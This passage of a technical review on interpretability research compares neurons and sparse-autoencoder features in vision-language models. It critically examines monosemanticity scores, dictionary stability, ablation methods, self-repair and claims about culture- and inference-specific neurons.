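$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n\neq m} \tilde{a}_n\,\tilde{a}_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\neq m} \tilde{a}_n\,\tilde{a}_m}$$

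This is the average similarity over all pairs of images, weighted by how strongly both images activate the unit. The printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. With that formula, a feature that is inactive on most images could never reach the scores near 1 that Pach and colleagues report, so they presumably divided by the total weight.

For example, suppose two photos of koalas have a similarity of 0.9, and a photo of a truck has a similarity of 0 to both. If a unit's rescaled activations are 1 and 0.8 for the koalas and 0.1 for the truck, multiplying the activations in each pair gives weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.08. The unit's score is the weighted average similarity, 0.72 / 0.98, or about 0.73. A unit that responds equally to all three photos scores 0.3.

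The table shows the results for CLIP's final output. The autoencoders are Matryoshka autoencoders, which also learn smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one. The last column shows the same measurement with a smaller CLIP model in place of DINOv2.

| Units | Average score | Best score | Average score with CLIP as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| As many features as original units | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
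| 4 times as many | 0.23 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| 64 times as many | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.54 |

When there are as many features as original units, about 90% of the features score higher than the original units, so the improvement doesn't come just from having more units. Features also score higher in SigLIP, a similar encoder, though in its earlier layers they average only 0.50 to 0.54, compared with 0.48 for the original units.

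To check the score against human judgment, Pach and colleagues showed people the 16 images that most strongly activated each of two units and asked which set looked more focused on one thing. The majority answer matched the score in about 79% of 1,000 comparisons, each with three answers. Agreement was 56% when the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1 and over 90% when they differed most.

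### Why the original units scored so low

These results don't show that features are more monosemantic than neurons in the sense used here, because the "original neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream or of CLIP's final output. Nothing in the architecture makes these coordinates likely to match concepts. The comparison left out CLIP's feed-forward neurons, which do have a privileged basis.

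The score also puts units that are active on most images at a disadvantage. Suppose a coordinate's activations follow a bell curve over 50,000 images. After rescaling, a typical image has an activation of about 0.5, so the activations add up to about 25,000. Suppose the 100 most active images all show churches and have activations of about 0.9. They contribute only 90 of the 25,000, and pairs of church images make up about 0.001% of the total weight. The score would hardly change if those 100 images showed 100 unrelated things instead.

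This seems to have happened in CLIP, where the original units at every layer average 0.0135 with a spread of no more than 0.0004. That average is presumably close to the similarity of two randomly chosen images. Scores this uniform don't show which units have coherent top images. The human raters did look at top images, and some of the units they rated came from CLIP's original output, but the published results don't list those comparisons separately.

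Features avoid this problem because they are inactive on most images, and they score higher when the autoencoder may use fewer of them per image. In one set of runs, the average score was 0.37 with one active feature per image, 0.16 with 20 and 0.07 with 50, while the share of the variation in CLIP's vectors that the features accounted for rose from 31% to 67% to 75%. A score of 1.00 isn't necessarily impressive either, since a feature that fires on just two nearly identical photos would get it.

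### Steering LLaVA from its image encoder

Pach and colleagues also inserted an autoencoder between the image encoder and the projector of LLaVA-1.5, set one feature to a fixed value at every patch, and passed the result to the language model. When they gave LLaVA a blank white image and asked for a short love poem, it first wrote about love and whiteness. As they increased the value of a feature for pencils, the poem began to include attributes of pencils and eventually mentioned only those. When they set a "knife" feature to increasingly negative values, LLaVA first described the knives on a cutting board as wooden utensils and then left them out, while still mentioning the board and the strawberries.

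In a larger test, they asked LLaVA to describe a picture in one word and measured how similar that word was to the images that most strongly activate the steered feature. For the blank image, the average similarity over 1,000 features rose from 0.212 without steering to 0.259 with it. For comparison, a photo has a similarity of 0.185 to a random class name and 0.283 to its correct one. The increase from steering was therefore about half the difference between a random class name and the correct one.

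These directions affect what LLaVA writes, even though the autoencoder was trained only on the image encoder. But the experiment doesn't show that features are better for steering, because it lacks a comparison with CLIP's own neurons or with random directions of the same size. And since the "pencil" feature is in the image encoder, it doesn't show how the language model represents pencils.

### Features inside the language model

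In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) used captioned images to train autoencoders at five layers of LLaVA-NeXT's language model, with about 32,000 features per layer. Human raters looked at examples from across each unit's range of activations, not just the strongest ones. They wrote one interpretation for images and another for text, then decided whether the two matched.

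The raters found both the features and the neurons highly interpretable, the features only slightly more so. The share judged multimodal rose in later layers for both. Far more neurons than features responded only to text.

Another test was less favorable to neurons. Rajaram and colleagues made LLaVA describe the wrong object by adding a vector to its visual tokens. The vector was the average for pictures of one class of object minus the average for another. They then tried to build these vectors from as few units as possible. Twenty features were enough for most of the steering effect, and neurons worked less well as units. The two results are compatible because a neuron can be easy to describe even if the model needs many neurons to represent one class of object.

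Sparse autoencoders should let researchers count how many concepts images and text share, but the answer depends heavily on how the autoencoders are trained, including which tokens are used. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) examined the most active 1% of features in LLaVA-1.5 and found that, for most classes examined, images and text for the same class activated some of the same features. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* took the dictionary of a text-only model and adapted it to the multimodal model built on it. The features stayed closest to the originals when the adaptation used only text tokens, and moved much further away in the early layers when it used visual tokens.

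In models that map images and text into a shared space, such as CLIP, features tend to split by modality. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, trained separate autoencoders on images and captions and looked for pairs of features that were active together. The image and text features for baseball had a correlation of 0.67, but the cosine similarity between their directions was only 0.58. Lee and colleagues also proved, for a simplified autoencoder, that if the directions differ at all and the dictionary is large enough, loss is lowest when the two modalities have separate features.

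A standard autoencoder might therefore produce separate features for baseball in pictures and baseball in text, even if the model represents them as one concept. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) found that a design that picks features one after another learned many more features that respond to both modalities. The share of multimodal features, like the share of multimodal neurons, depends partly on the method.

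### Different dictionaries for the same model

If features were the true units of a model, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched each feature with its best counterpart in the other autoencoder and counted it as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder vectors $e_i$ and the decoder vectors $d_i$. The pairs shared 42% of their features in Pythia 160M, a small text model, but only 30% in Llama 3 8B with a dictionary of 131,000 features.

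Training more autoencoders reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine, about 35% of the features in each still had no match in the others. Many of these had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could use that description to predict quite accurately where the feature was active. Its closest counterpart in another autoencoder responded to small groups of characters inside longer words. A convincing label therefore doesn't guarantee that a second autoencoder would find the same feature.

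In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, with 16,384 features each. On average, a feature reappeared in another run about 75% of the time, and most features reappeared either in nearly all runs or in almost none. Part of the difference from 42% may come from a looser matching rule, since they compared only $d_i$. The models and dictionary sizes were also different.

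They then tested whether the unstable features matter, removing four of them for every stable one because unstable features are active less than half as often. Removing the unstable features still did much less damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions. Many of the unstable features responded to word fragments or punctuation.

The unstable features also occupied similar regions of the space in different runs, even when the individual directions differed. Suppose a model represents dogs in a plane, with size along one axis and length of coat along the other. One dictionary could contain the features "large" and "long-haired", while another could contain "large and long-haired" and "large and short-haired". Both pairs span the same plane but give different lists of concepts. In cases like this, the plane may be a better unit than any direction in it.

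### Splitting, combining and absorbing

The features also depend on the size of the dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared eight dictionaries for the same layer of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 features. Adding some features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one improved the reconstruction, because they captured information the smaller one had missed. Other features were more specific versions of what the smaller dictionary already contained. In earlier research, for example, a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded text.

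Larger dictionaries also combine concepts. Suppose "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and a blue square adds both to the residual stream. Two separate features would each have an activation of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A single "blue square" feature could produce the same vector with an activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. With three colors and three shapes, the loss is therefore lower with nine combined features than with six basic ones, if the dictionary has room for them.

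Leask and colleagues found such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the directions of the first. A feature for Einstein broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. They conclude that researchers should choose a dictionary size to suit the task. In *SAE++*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) use these layers of concepts in Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 and LLaVA. They train both levels together, so that features for trucks and jeeps can share a higher-level feature for vehicles.

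Absorption is harder to notice. A general feature stops responding to some of its examples because a more specific feature covers them. Paulo and Belrose describe a feature for words starting with "L" that may not respond to "lion" because "lion" has its own feature. Similarly, a "dog" feature could respond to every breed except dalmatians. Its top images would all show dogs, but an auditor who relied on it would miss dalmatians. Paulo and Belrose found no absorption in their own dictionaries, though they note that the available test may not suit those dictionaries.

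### What the reconstruction leaves out

An autoencoder also describes the model only approximately. The three autoencoders trained on Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65% of the variation in its activations, so their features missed up to 35%. In the largest autoencoder, 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

Even a reconstruction that looks good can make the model less accurate. When Rajaram and colleagues replaced LLaVA-NeXT's visual tokens with autoencoder reconstructions, its accuracy on questions about pictures fell only slightly, but when they replaced all tokens, including the text, it fell almost to the level of guessing. They suspect this happened because they trained the autoencoders mostly on captions and simple instructions but tested the model on harder multiple-choice questions. If so, an autoencoder that works for captions may miss much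 of what the model does in other tasks.

If we already know which concept we want to detect, linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled examples, may work better than sparse autoencoders. Feldhus and Kopf cite results from 2025 in which sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes.

### The case for going back to neurons

Neurons are part of the model, so unlike sparse features, they require no extra training and leave no reconstruction error. Two research teams that study the same copy of LLaVA will find the same neurons. The main objection to using neurons as units has been that a model spreads each task over too many of them.

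Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier comparisons made neurons look worse than they are. They studied circuits, which are sets of units that are enough for a model to do a particular task. Their main task for Llama 3.1 8B was to choose the right verb form, such as "are" after "The parents". To test a circuit, they replaced the activations of all other units with averages and computed

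$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

where $m$ is the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong verb forms. If the whole model prefers "are" by 4 points, the circuit alone prefers it by 3.8, and the model has no preference when every unit has its average value, the faithfulness is 0.95. They also removed the circuit and kept everything else, to check that the rest of the model could no longer do the task.

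Earlier studies had compared features with the coordinates of a feed-forward network's output. The output adds the neurons' contributions together, so it has no privileged basis. The comparison by Pach and colleagues has the same weakness. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations instead, the circuits became about 100 times smaller, but were still somewhat larger than those made of features. A better method for estimating each unit's effect closed this gap. About 200 neurons were then enough for nearly perfect results, similar to the number of features needed.

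Researchers found groups of neurons for the intermediate steps in answering questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", where one step is "Texas". Changing just one neuron that promotes capitals switched the answer from the capital to the state for most of the 50 questions tested.

This is strong evidence that neurons are practical units for tracing how a text model does a task, but weaker evidence that they carry single concepts. A circuit of 200 neurons shows how many neurons one task needs, but not how many other tasks each neuron takes part in. A neuron that responds to both doughnuts and carrots could belong to two small circuits. Some labels in the Dallas example are also loose. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the group that promotes "Austin" has a description about words ending in "un". Arora and colleagues note that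 a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### A fair comparison in a multimodal model

None of these studies settles which unit is better in a multimodal model. Pach and colleagues didn't test feed-forward neurons, Rajaram and colleagues rated only about 250 units, and Arora and colleagues used only text.

A fair test could train an autoencoder on the activations of the 11,008 neurons in one feed-forward layer of LLaVA-1.5, with a dictionary of 11,008 features. Both kinds of unit would then draw on the same information and be equal in number. The number of active units per token should also be equal. If the autoencoder may use 20 features, the researchers should keep the 20 neurons that contribute most and set the others to zero. They could then repeat the test with larger dictionaries to measure how much the extra features help.

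A fair comparison would need to describe neurons and features using the same images and text, and test the descriptions on the same near misses, such as castles and town halls for a "church" unit. Researchers should sample units at random and include those that are never active, because comparing the best features with average neurons would favor features. They should also train several autoencoders and report how many of the well-described features appear in all of them.

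In tests of what the model uses, anything the autoencoder fails to reconstruct should count against the features. A random rotation of the 11,008 activations would be a useful control. If neurons did no better than the rotated axes, there would be little reason to prefer them to any other set of directions. Another useful control would be an autoencoder trained on a version of the model with random weights, since even features from untrained text models can get plausible descriptions, as Gerasimov and colleagues point out.

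## Whether changing neurons changes the concept in the output

The best evidence that a model uses a neuron comes from experiments in which researchers change the neuron's activation and compare the output before and after. However, the results depend on the replacement value, the neurons chosen for comparison, and how researchers measure the output.

### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

Suppose a model names the church in 90 of 100 photos of churches and the car in 90 of 100 photos of cars. We then switch off one neuron at a time:

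| Neuron switched off | Churches named | Cars named |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 90 |
| Random neuron | 88 | 89 |
| Neuron A | 60 | 88 |
| Neuron B | 60 | 58 |

A neuron is necessary for a concept to the extent that the model does worse on the concept without it. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measure necessity as

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{random off}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{chosen off}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{intact}}}$$

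For churches, neurons A and B both score (88 − 60) / 90, or about 0.31. Comparing them with a random neuron accounts for the damage that removing any neuron would do.

A set of units is sufficient for a task if the model can still do the task when everything outside the set is disabled. No one expects a single neuron to pass that test, so researchers instead raise the activation of a neuron associated with churches, for example, and check whether the model mentions a church when the photo doesn't show one. This test is weaker because the rest of the model is still working.

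Specificity is the degree to which an intervention changes the targeted concept without changing anything else. Neuron A is fairly specific to churches, but neuron B is not and might help the model write nouns in general. An experiment with only church photos couldn't tell them apart. Li and Subramani measure specificity as the damage to a task from removing the units selected for it, minus the average damage to that task from removing the units selected for other tasks.

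In a study of five text models, removing the attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks selected for a different task harmed performance almost as much as removing those selected for the task being tested. The gap was only 0.7 points with one selection method and 5.4 with another. Sets of single neurons were much more specific to their task. Any claim that a set of units belongs to a task therefore needs a test on other tasks.

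### What replaces the activation

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 7 for a photo of a church and 5 for the same photo after we edit out the church. Its average activation on other photos is also 5. Only 2 of the 7 units depend on the church, but setting the activation to zero removes all 7.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all such interventions on a common scale. If $a$ is the original activation, $a'$ is the activation for the matching input without the concept, and $v$ is the new value, the "dose" is

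$$\lambda = \frac{2(m-v)}{a'-a}, \qquad m = \frac{a+a'}{2}$$

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, and −1 gives it the value it would have without the church. These are the doses for our example:

| Intervention | New activation | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | +1 |
| Value from the photo without the church | 5 | −1 |
| Average over photos, 1% of them with churches | 5.02 | −0.98 |
| Average over photos, half of them with churches | 6 | 0 |
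| Zero | 0 | −6 |
| Doubling | 14 | +8 |

Suppose a neuron always outputs about 5. Setting it to zero moves it far from its usual value, so if the model stops mentioning the church, the reason might be only that later layers work badly without their usual input. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) calls the zero point arbitrary and prefers averages or values from other inputs, which remove only the information that varies between inputs. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that a reduced model needed more components to keep working when the rest were set to zero than when they were set to their averages.

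Many feed-forward neurons are close to zero on most tokens, so the choice of replacement value matters less for them. But if researchers set thousands of neurons to zero at once, that combination of values may never occur naturally, even if each value does on its own.

Replacing a neuron's activation with its average can mislead too. If a neuron's activation is 10 for churches and 0 for everything else, its average over a dataset that is half churches is 5, a value it never has. That average also keeps half of the church signal. Activations from other inputs are values the neuron actually takes, but they can hide an effect. LLaVA's doughnut-and-carrot neuron responds to both foods, so replacing its activation on a doughnut photo with its activation on a carrot photo changes almost nothing, and we might wrongly conclude that the neuron has nothing to do with doughnuts. *Optimal ablation for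 interpretability* (2024) searches for the constant that lets the model perform best, so that any remaining damage is less likely to come from a badly chosen value.

Amplification usually takes a neuron beyond its natural range. A neuron's output vector is fixed, so a large enough activation makes the words that vector promotes likely, whatever the neuron normally responds to. *Towards Interpretable Hallucination Analysis and Mitigation in LVLMs via Contrastive Neuron Steering* (2026) tests this kind of amplification on sparse-autoencoder features, which it calls neurons. Slightly amplifying one dog feature made a model mention dogs in some unrelated scenes, but in a complex scene a visible effect required a weight of 500. Removing a dog from a description took a weight of −100 on one feature, or −10 on each of three. An effect that appears only at a weight of 500 is poor evidence of what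 the feature does at its usual strength.

### Choosing a fair comparison

Researchers also have to check that they have removed the component they meant to remove. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found a mistake in existing code for removing attention heads from GPT-2. The code set part of the attention block's output to zero, but by then the block had already mixed the contributions of all its heads. The effects measured this way correlated at only 0.057 with those from a corrected version, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The same mistake can happen with neurons, because setting one coordinate of a feed-forward network's output to zero removes a small part of every neuron's contribution instead of removing one neuron.

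Some units always look important by chance, so Huang selected five attention heads using half of the examples, tested them on the other half, and compared their effect with that of 1,000 random sets of five. The selected heads mattered for copying words. Removing them lowered the log-probability of the right answer in a word-copying task by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers.

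It was much less clear whether these neurons were specific to copying. Removing them also hurt arithmetic, and the difference between the two tasks was only slightly larger than for most random sets of neurons (p = 0.078). In a larger repeat, the difference shrank and p rose to 0.274. So an effect can hold up well on new examples even when the evidence that it is specific to one task weakens.

Control neurons should match the selected neurons in activity and layer as well as number, because random neurons may be nearly inactive, as in the noise tests on noun neurons, and neurons in some layers matter more than those in others. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) used random neurons from the same layers as controls for neurons linked to false answers in text models. Suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by about 2.4 points on one set of questions and 0.9 on another,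 and suppressing the random neurons did not reproduce these drops. The effect is real but small, and without the control it would be hard to distinguish from general damage to the model.

The measure of performance also needs to be sensitive enough to show an effect. GPT-2 got none of Huang's arithmetic problems right, so its accuracy could not fall. It got 99.5% of the copying examples right, but changing an attention head could greatly lower the probability of the right answer without changing any answers. Measuring that probability can reveal changes in both cases.

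Neuropsychology offers a way to test whether damaging neurons has a specific effect. Damage to the brain's language regions can ruin a person's speech but leave their logical reasoning intact. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same approach to a model's neurons. It selects neurons using one task, then tests whether damaging them reduces performance more on related tasks than on unrelated ones. It excludes the task used for selection, because a drop there would be expected.

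### When other units compensate

If switching off a neuron changes nothing, the model may still have been using it. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer of a language model was removed, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables units during training and would be an obvious cause of such backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that many models also compensate when a single attention head is removed, but that the effect is imperfect and noisy.

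Ahmad and colleagues argue that "self-repair" is usually a misleading name, because the other units keep following the same rules after a neuron is switched off. Suppose a church neuron adds 3 to the score for the word "church", and a later neuron always subtracts half of whatever the church neuron adds. Together they raise the score by 1.5. If we switch off the church neuron, we remove its 3, but the later neuron no longer subtracts 1.5, so the score falls by only 1.5. The later neuron seems to have repaired half the damage, although its rule hasn't changed.

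To test this, Ahmad and colleagues asked four text models whether statements were true or false, and varied the dose on one or two important neurons. If a later unit had switched on only after the damage, its contribution would have stayed flat and then jumped. If it followed a fixed rule, its contribution $E$ would change in a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the important neurons, and $\gamma$ is negative for a unit that opposes them. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the contributions at intermediate doses fairly well. Ahmad and colleagues had picked units that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so these proportions don't apply to neurons in general.

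On this account, switching off a neuron correctly measures how much the output depends on it but understates what the neuron contributes. Duplicate neurons cause a different problem. If two neurons each add 3 points to the score for "church", and the word needs only 2 points from them to win, the model will still write "church" after we switch off either one. Only switching off both would change the word. But the score would fall each time, which is another reason to look at more than the final answer.

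### Neurons for 25 cultures

*Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* has one of the best designs for testing specificity in multimodal models. Its questions about pictures come from 39 country-language pairs, such as Brazil and Portuguese. The researchers pooled some of these, such as all the Spanish-speaking countries, leaving 25 "cultures". They used English translations throughout so that the neurons they found would not simply be responding to a particular language.

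They selected neurons using one half of the questions (5,178) and tested them on the other (5,196). For the selection, they used only questions the model had answered correctly, and recorded how often each neuron's Swish factor was above zero for each culture. They then compared four ways of ranking the neurons, by firing rate, entropy, deviation and margin, which Zhao, Schuller and Sisman later used for emotions.

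For each culture, researchers switched off the top 1% of neurons by setting the Swish factor to zero, then tested the model on questions about that culture and about the others. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Ranking | Qwen2.5-VL: same culture | Others | Pangea: same culture | Others | LLaVA-1.6: same culture | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firing rate | +0.96 | +1.07 | +1.00 | +0.89 | −2.50 | −2.74 |
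| Entropy | +0.56 | +0.61 | −0.74 | −0.37 | −4.43 | −4.44 |
| Deviation | −4.64 | −1.31 | −4.20 | −1.34 | −1.46 | −0.53 |
| Margin | −5.52 | −0.64 | −4.33 | −0.72 | −1.39 | −0.63 |
| Random neurons | −0.19 | n/a | +1.02 | n/a | −0.50 | n/a |

In Qwen2.5-VL, removing the neurons with the largest margins for a culture lowers the score on that culture by 5.52 points and on the others by 0.64. It also changes 12.6% of the answers about that culture and 4.3% of the others, about as many as removing random neurons does. Results are similar in Pangea, which has a closely related language model.

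The entropy results for LLaVA-1.6 show why each set of neurons must also be tested on other cultures. Changing the neurons selected by entropy lowered scores on their own culture by 4.43 points, against 0.50 for random neurons. On that evidence alone, entropy might have seemed the best way to find LLaVA's culture neurons. But changing the same neurons lowered scores on the other cultures by 4.44 points, so the effect was not detectably specific to one culture.

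The random control is fairly weak because the researchers used one random set of neurons for all cultures and did not match its layers to those of the selected neurons. Neurons selected for other cultures are a better control because they come from the same ranking and there are just as many of them.

LLaVA-1.6 provides much weaker evidence for culture neurons. With the margin, it loses 1.39 points on the same culture and 0.63 on the others, a gap of 0.76. About 9.6% of its answers about the same culture changed. If each change helped or hurt at random, an average over 25 cultures of this size would typically move by about half a point. The gap is only about one and a half times what chance would typically produce, compared with about eight times in Qwen2.5-VL.

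The top 1% is also a large set, about 5,300 neurons per culture. According to the paper, 65,101 neurons make up 12.27% of those in Qwen2.5-VL, so the model has about 530,000 in total. The margin assigns each neuron to only one culture, so if all 25 cultures get their full 1%, a quarter of the model's neurons count as culture-sensitive.

Many of these neurons probably have only a slight preference for a culture. In Qwen2.5-VL, a typical neuron's firing rate varies between cultures with a standard deviation of only about 1.5 percentage points. The researchers state that they don't claim the selected neurons are dedicated to a culture.

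Results for single countries or languages are less reliable. In a repeat of the experiment with six Indian languages, removing the neurons selected for Marathi raised accuracy on the Marathi questions by 4.0 points, a net gain of only four answers out of 101. Across the six languages, removing a language's neurons changed accuracy on that language's questions by between −3.0 and +4.0 points. Effects were somewhat clearer for Spanish-speaking countries, with drops of 6.8 points for Mexico and 5.1 for Chile.

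Like the sets of anger neurons, the 5,300 neurons selected for India may not include any that represent India itself. Some might respond to sweets such as tilgul, which is pictured in one of the questions, and others to saris or to the word "India" in the question.

### Five units in LLaVA

In *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026) removed much smaller sets of units. They were looking for units that predict whether a multimodal model will answer correctly. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of LLaVA-1.5, picked the five units in layer 31 that it relied on most, and switched them off. They also removed units from Qwen2-VL and from PaliGemma, a smaller model from Google.

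| Model | Units switched off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 200 questions | None | 54.5% |
| | One selected unit | 54.5% |
| | Five selected units | 52.5% |
| | Five random units | 54.5% |
| PaliGemma, 100 questions | None | 97.0% |
| | Ten most predictive units | 96.3% |
| | 1,000 random units | 96.0% |
| Qwen2-VL, 100 questions | None | 55.0% |
| | 1,000 random units | 56.0% |
| | 2,000 random units | 57.0% |

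Changing any one of the five LLaVA units alone had no effect on accuracy, even when Mann and colleagues forced its activation to +100 or −100. Self-repair, in which later layers compensate for a change, can't explain this because the units are in layer 31, the last layer. Changing the units might still have affected the model's confidence without changing its answers.

Removing all five units lowered accuracy by 2.0 points, a net loss of four correct answers out of 200. If four answers changed and each was equally likely to get better or worse, all four would get worse about one time in 16. Mann and colleagues also report that removing the same five units in any of six layers, including layer 31, changed accuracy by less than 1%, which conflicts with the 2.0-point drop.

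They emphasize a larger drop on questions about identifying objects, from 100% to 91.7%. But 91.7% is 11 out of 12, so the drop could come from one wrong answer to 12 questions, or two to 24. This is very little evidence for their conclusion that LLaVA depends on a fragile bottleneck near the end of the network.

The ablated units are dimensions of the residual stream rather than neurons in the strict sense. Mann and colleagues describe 1,000 units as about half of PaliGemma's hidden size of 2,048, and 2,000 as 56% of Qwen2-VL's 3,584, and these hidden sizes are the widths of the residual stream. A companion paper, *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026), also places the ablation there. Switching off one of these units removes everything that attention and the neurons have added to that dimension up to that point. The experiment therefore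 does not show what LLaVA's feed-forward neurons do.

The Qwen2-VL results are hard to interpret because the model got only 55% of the questions right before the researchers removed anything. If these were yes-or-no questions, guessing would give 50%, and with 100 questions the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so the model may have been guessing already and couldn't get much worse. The companion paper reports that Qwen2-VL gets 87.4% right on a standard set of yes-or-no questions about which objects are in a picture, so that set would have been a fairer test.

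Some of the numbers also look wrong. Removing Qwen2-VL's entire feed-forward block in layer 25 reportedly gave 65.0%, which is 10 points above the baseline but is listed as a gain of 5.0. PaliGemma's 96.3% is impossible with exactly 100 questions.

PaliGemma's other results are more informative because it answered 97% of the questions correctly, which left plenty of room for its accuracy to fall. It lost only one correct answer when the researchers removed 1,000 random units from layer 15 of 18. Either the information it needed for these questions was spread very widely, or the code did not remove the units it was supposed to. Huang found a mistake in the code for attention heads, so checking the activations directly would be worthwhile.

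### Units that every task needs

*Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* reports much larger effects. The researchers looked for units that mattered in both text and multimodal models when the models solved math problems. Their "neurons" are rows or columns of weight matrices, including those in attention. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the text model Qwen2.5-Math-7B shared 4,703 of these units, about 75% of all the units selected in either model. Most of the shared units were in the part of attention that computes keys, which help determine how much attention each token receives.

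They then removed the shared units, or the same number of random units from the same layers and types of weight matrix. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| Test | Intact | Shared units removed | Random units removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista (mathematics with pictures) | 48.8 | 0 | 36.4 |
| ScienceQA (science questions) | 54.5 | 0 | 45.6 |
| POPE (whether an object is in the picture) | 86.2 | 0 | 75.9 |
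| MME (mostly perception) | 1,681 | 0 | 1,510 |

The other two multimodal models they tested also scored zero on every benchmark without the shared units. The researchers conclude that the units are "both necessary and specific" to multi-step inference. The random control supports the claim that the units are necessary, but the POPE results contradict the claim that they are specific. POPE's questions, such as whether there is a chair in the picture, require hardly any inference. If the units were specific to inference, the models should have kept most of their POPE scores without them.

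A score of zero is also far below what guessing would give, as with Qwen2-Audio's text exam. The damaged model had probably stopped producing usable answers, so its scores can't show which ability it lost.

The selection method makes this unsurprising. The researchers kept a unit if removing it changed the output of its own layer by more than a set threshold on every input in their collection of mathematical problems. They did not check whether the unit mattered less for other kinds of input. A unit that contributes strongly to every token of every text would pass, and so would one that the model needs just to write grammatical sentences.

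The researchers also amplified single units while the models solved mathematical problems, and recorded which tokens appeared most often in the output. One unit was associated with "cube", "square" and "round", and another with numbers. GPT-4o judged that 80.4% of the units in Qwen2.5-VL-7B were related to mathematics. But solutions to mathematical problems contain many numbers and words for shapes even without amplification. The score counts how often a token appears during amplification without subtracting how often it appears normally, so it can't separate the unit's effect from the subject of the problems.

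Other studies have found units that entire models depend on, without linking them to a particular ability. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2025), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, ranked LLaVA-1.5's feed-forward neurons by how active they were on photos of one kind of object, such as dogs, and switched them off in that order. The model stopped producing any text after they switched off five neurons. Five were also enough when the photos showed cats, cars, sofas or any of six other kinds of object. For InstructBLIP, it took between 1,200 and 10,600 neurons.

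If Lu and colleagues had tested only dogs, they could have correctly reported that five neurons were highly active on dogs and that LLaVA could no longer describe a dog without them. It would still have been wrong to call them "dog neurons".

Several of the researchers who found the shared inference units also worked on *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of units in text models that are highly active across general knowledge, mathematics, programming and several languages. Removing 90 of these units from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, or 0.0072% of its total, reduced every benchmark score to zero, while removing 90 random units had little effect.

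Scores were still zero when Ji and colleagues replaced the activations with their averages over a response, so the collapse was not just a side effect of setting activations to zero. The model apparently depends on these units varying from token to token, even though they are active in every task. The shared inference units also seem better described as indispensable to the model as a whole, which is almost the opposite of carrying a specific concept.

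### From a set of neurons to a single one

The culture neurons and the emotion neurons come much closer to being specific, but researchers tested them in sets of thousands. A few neurons in a set might produce nearly all of its effect, every neuron might contribute a little, or different neurons might matter for different pictures.

If the 5.52 points of accuracy that Qwen2.5-VL loses were spread evenly over 5,300 neurons, each would account for about 0.001 points. With about 208 test questions per culture, one answer is worth about 0.5 points, so removing one neuron would almost never change the accuracy. A search for individual culture neurons would have to measure the probability of the right answer instead. Researchers could also split the set of neurons in half, test each half, and keep splitting any half that still had an effect, although both halves could look unimportant if each contained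 neurons that duplicate the other's effect.

Li and Subramani found signs that models use different neurons for different examples of the same task. For each example, they selected the 10% of neurons that contributed most to the answer. Typically, only about 4% of those neurons appeared in at least half of the task's examples. The recurring neurons were still important for the task and fairly specific to it. But when contributions were estimated in two ways, only 16% of the neurons selected by either method were selected by both, so the list of important neurons depends a lot on the method.

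A single neuron can still have a large effect. Ahmad and colleagues found one in Llama-3-8B that influences whether the model calls a statement true or false. They used pairs of statements that differed only in the fact that made one true and the other false. When they replaced the neuron's activation for one statement with its activation for the other, the model's preference for the right answer fell by 53%.

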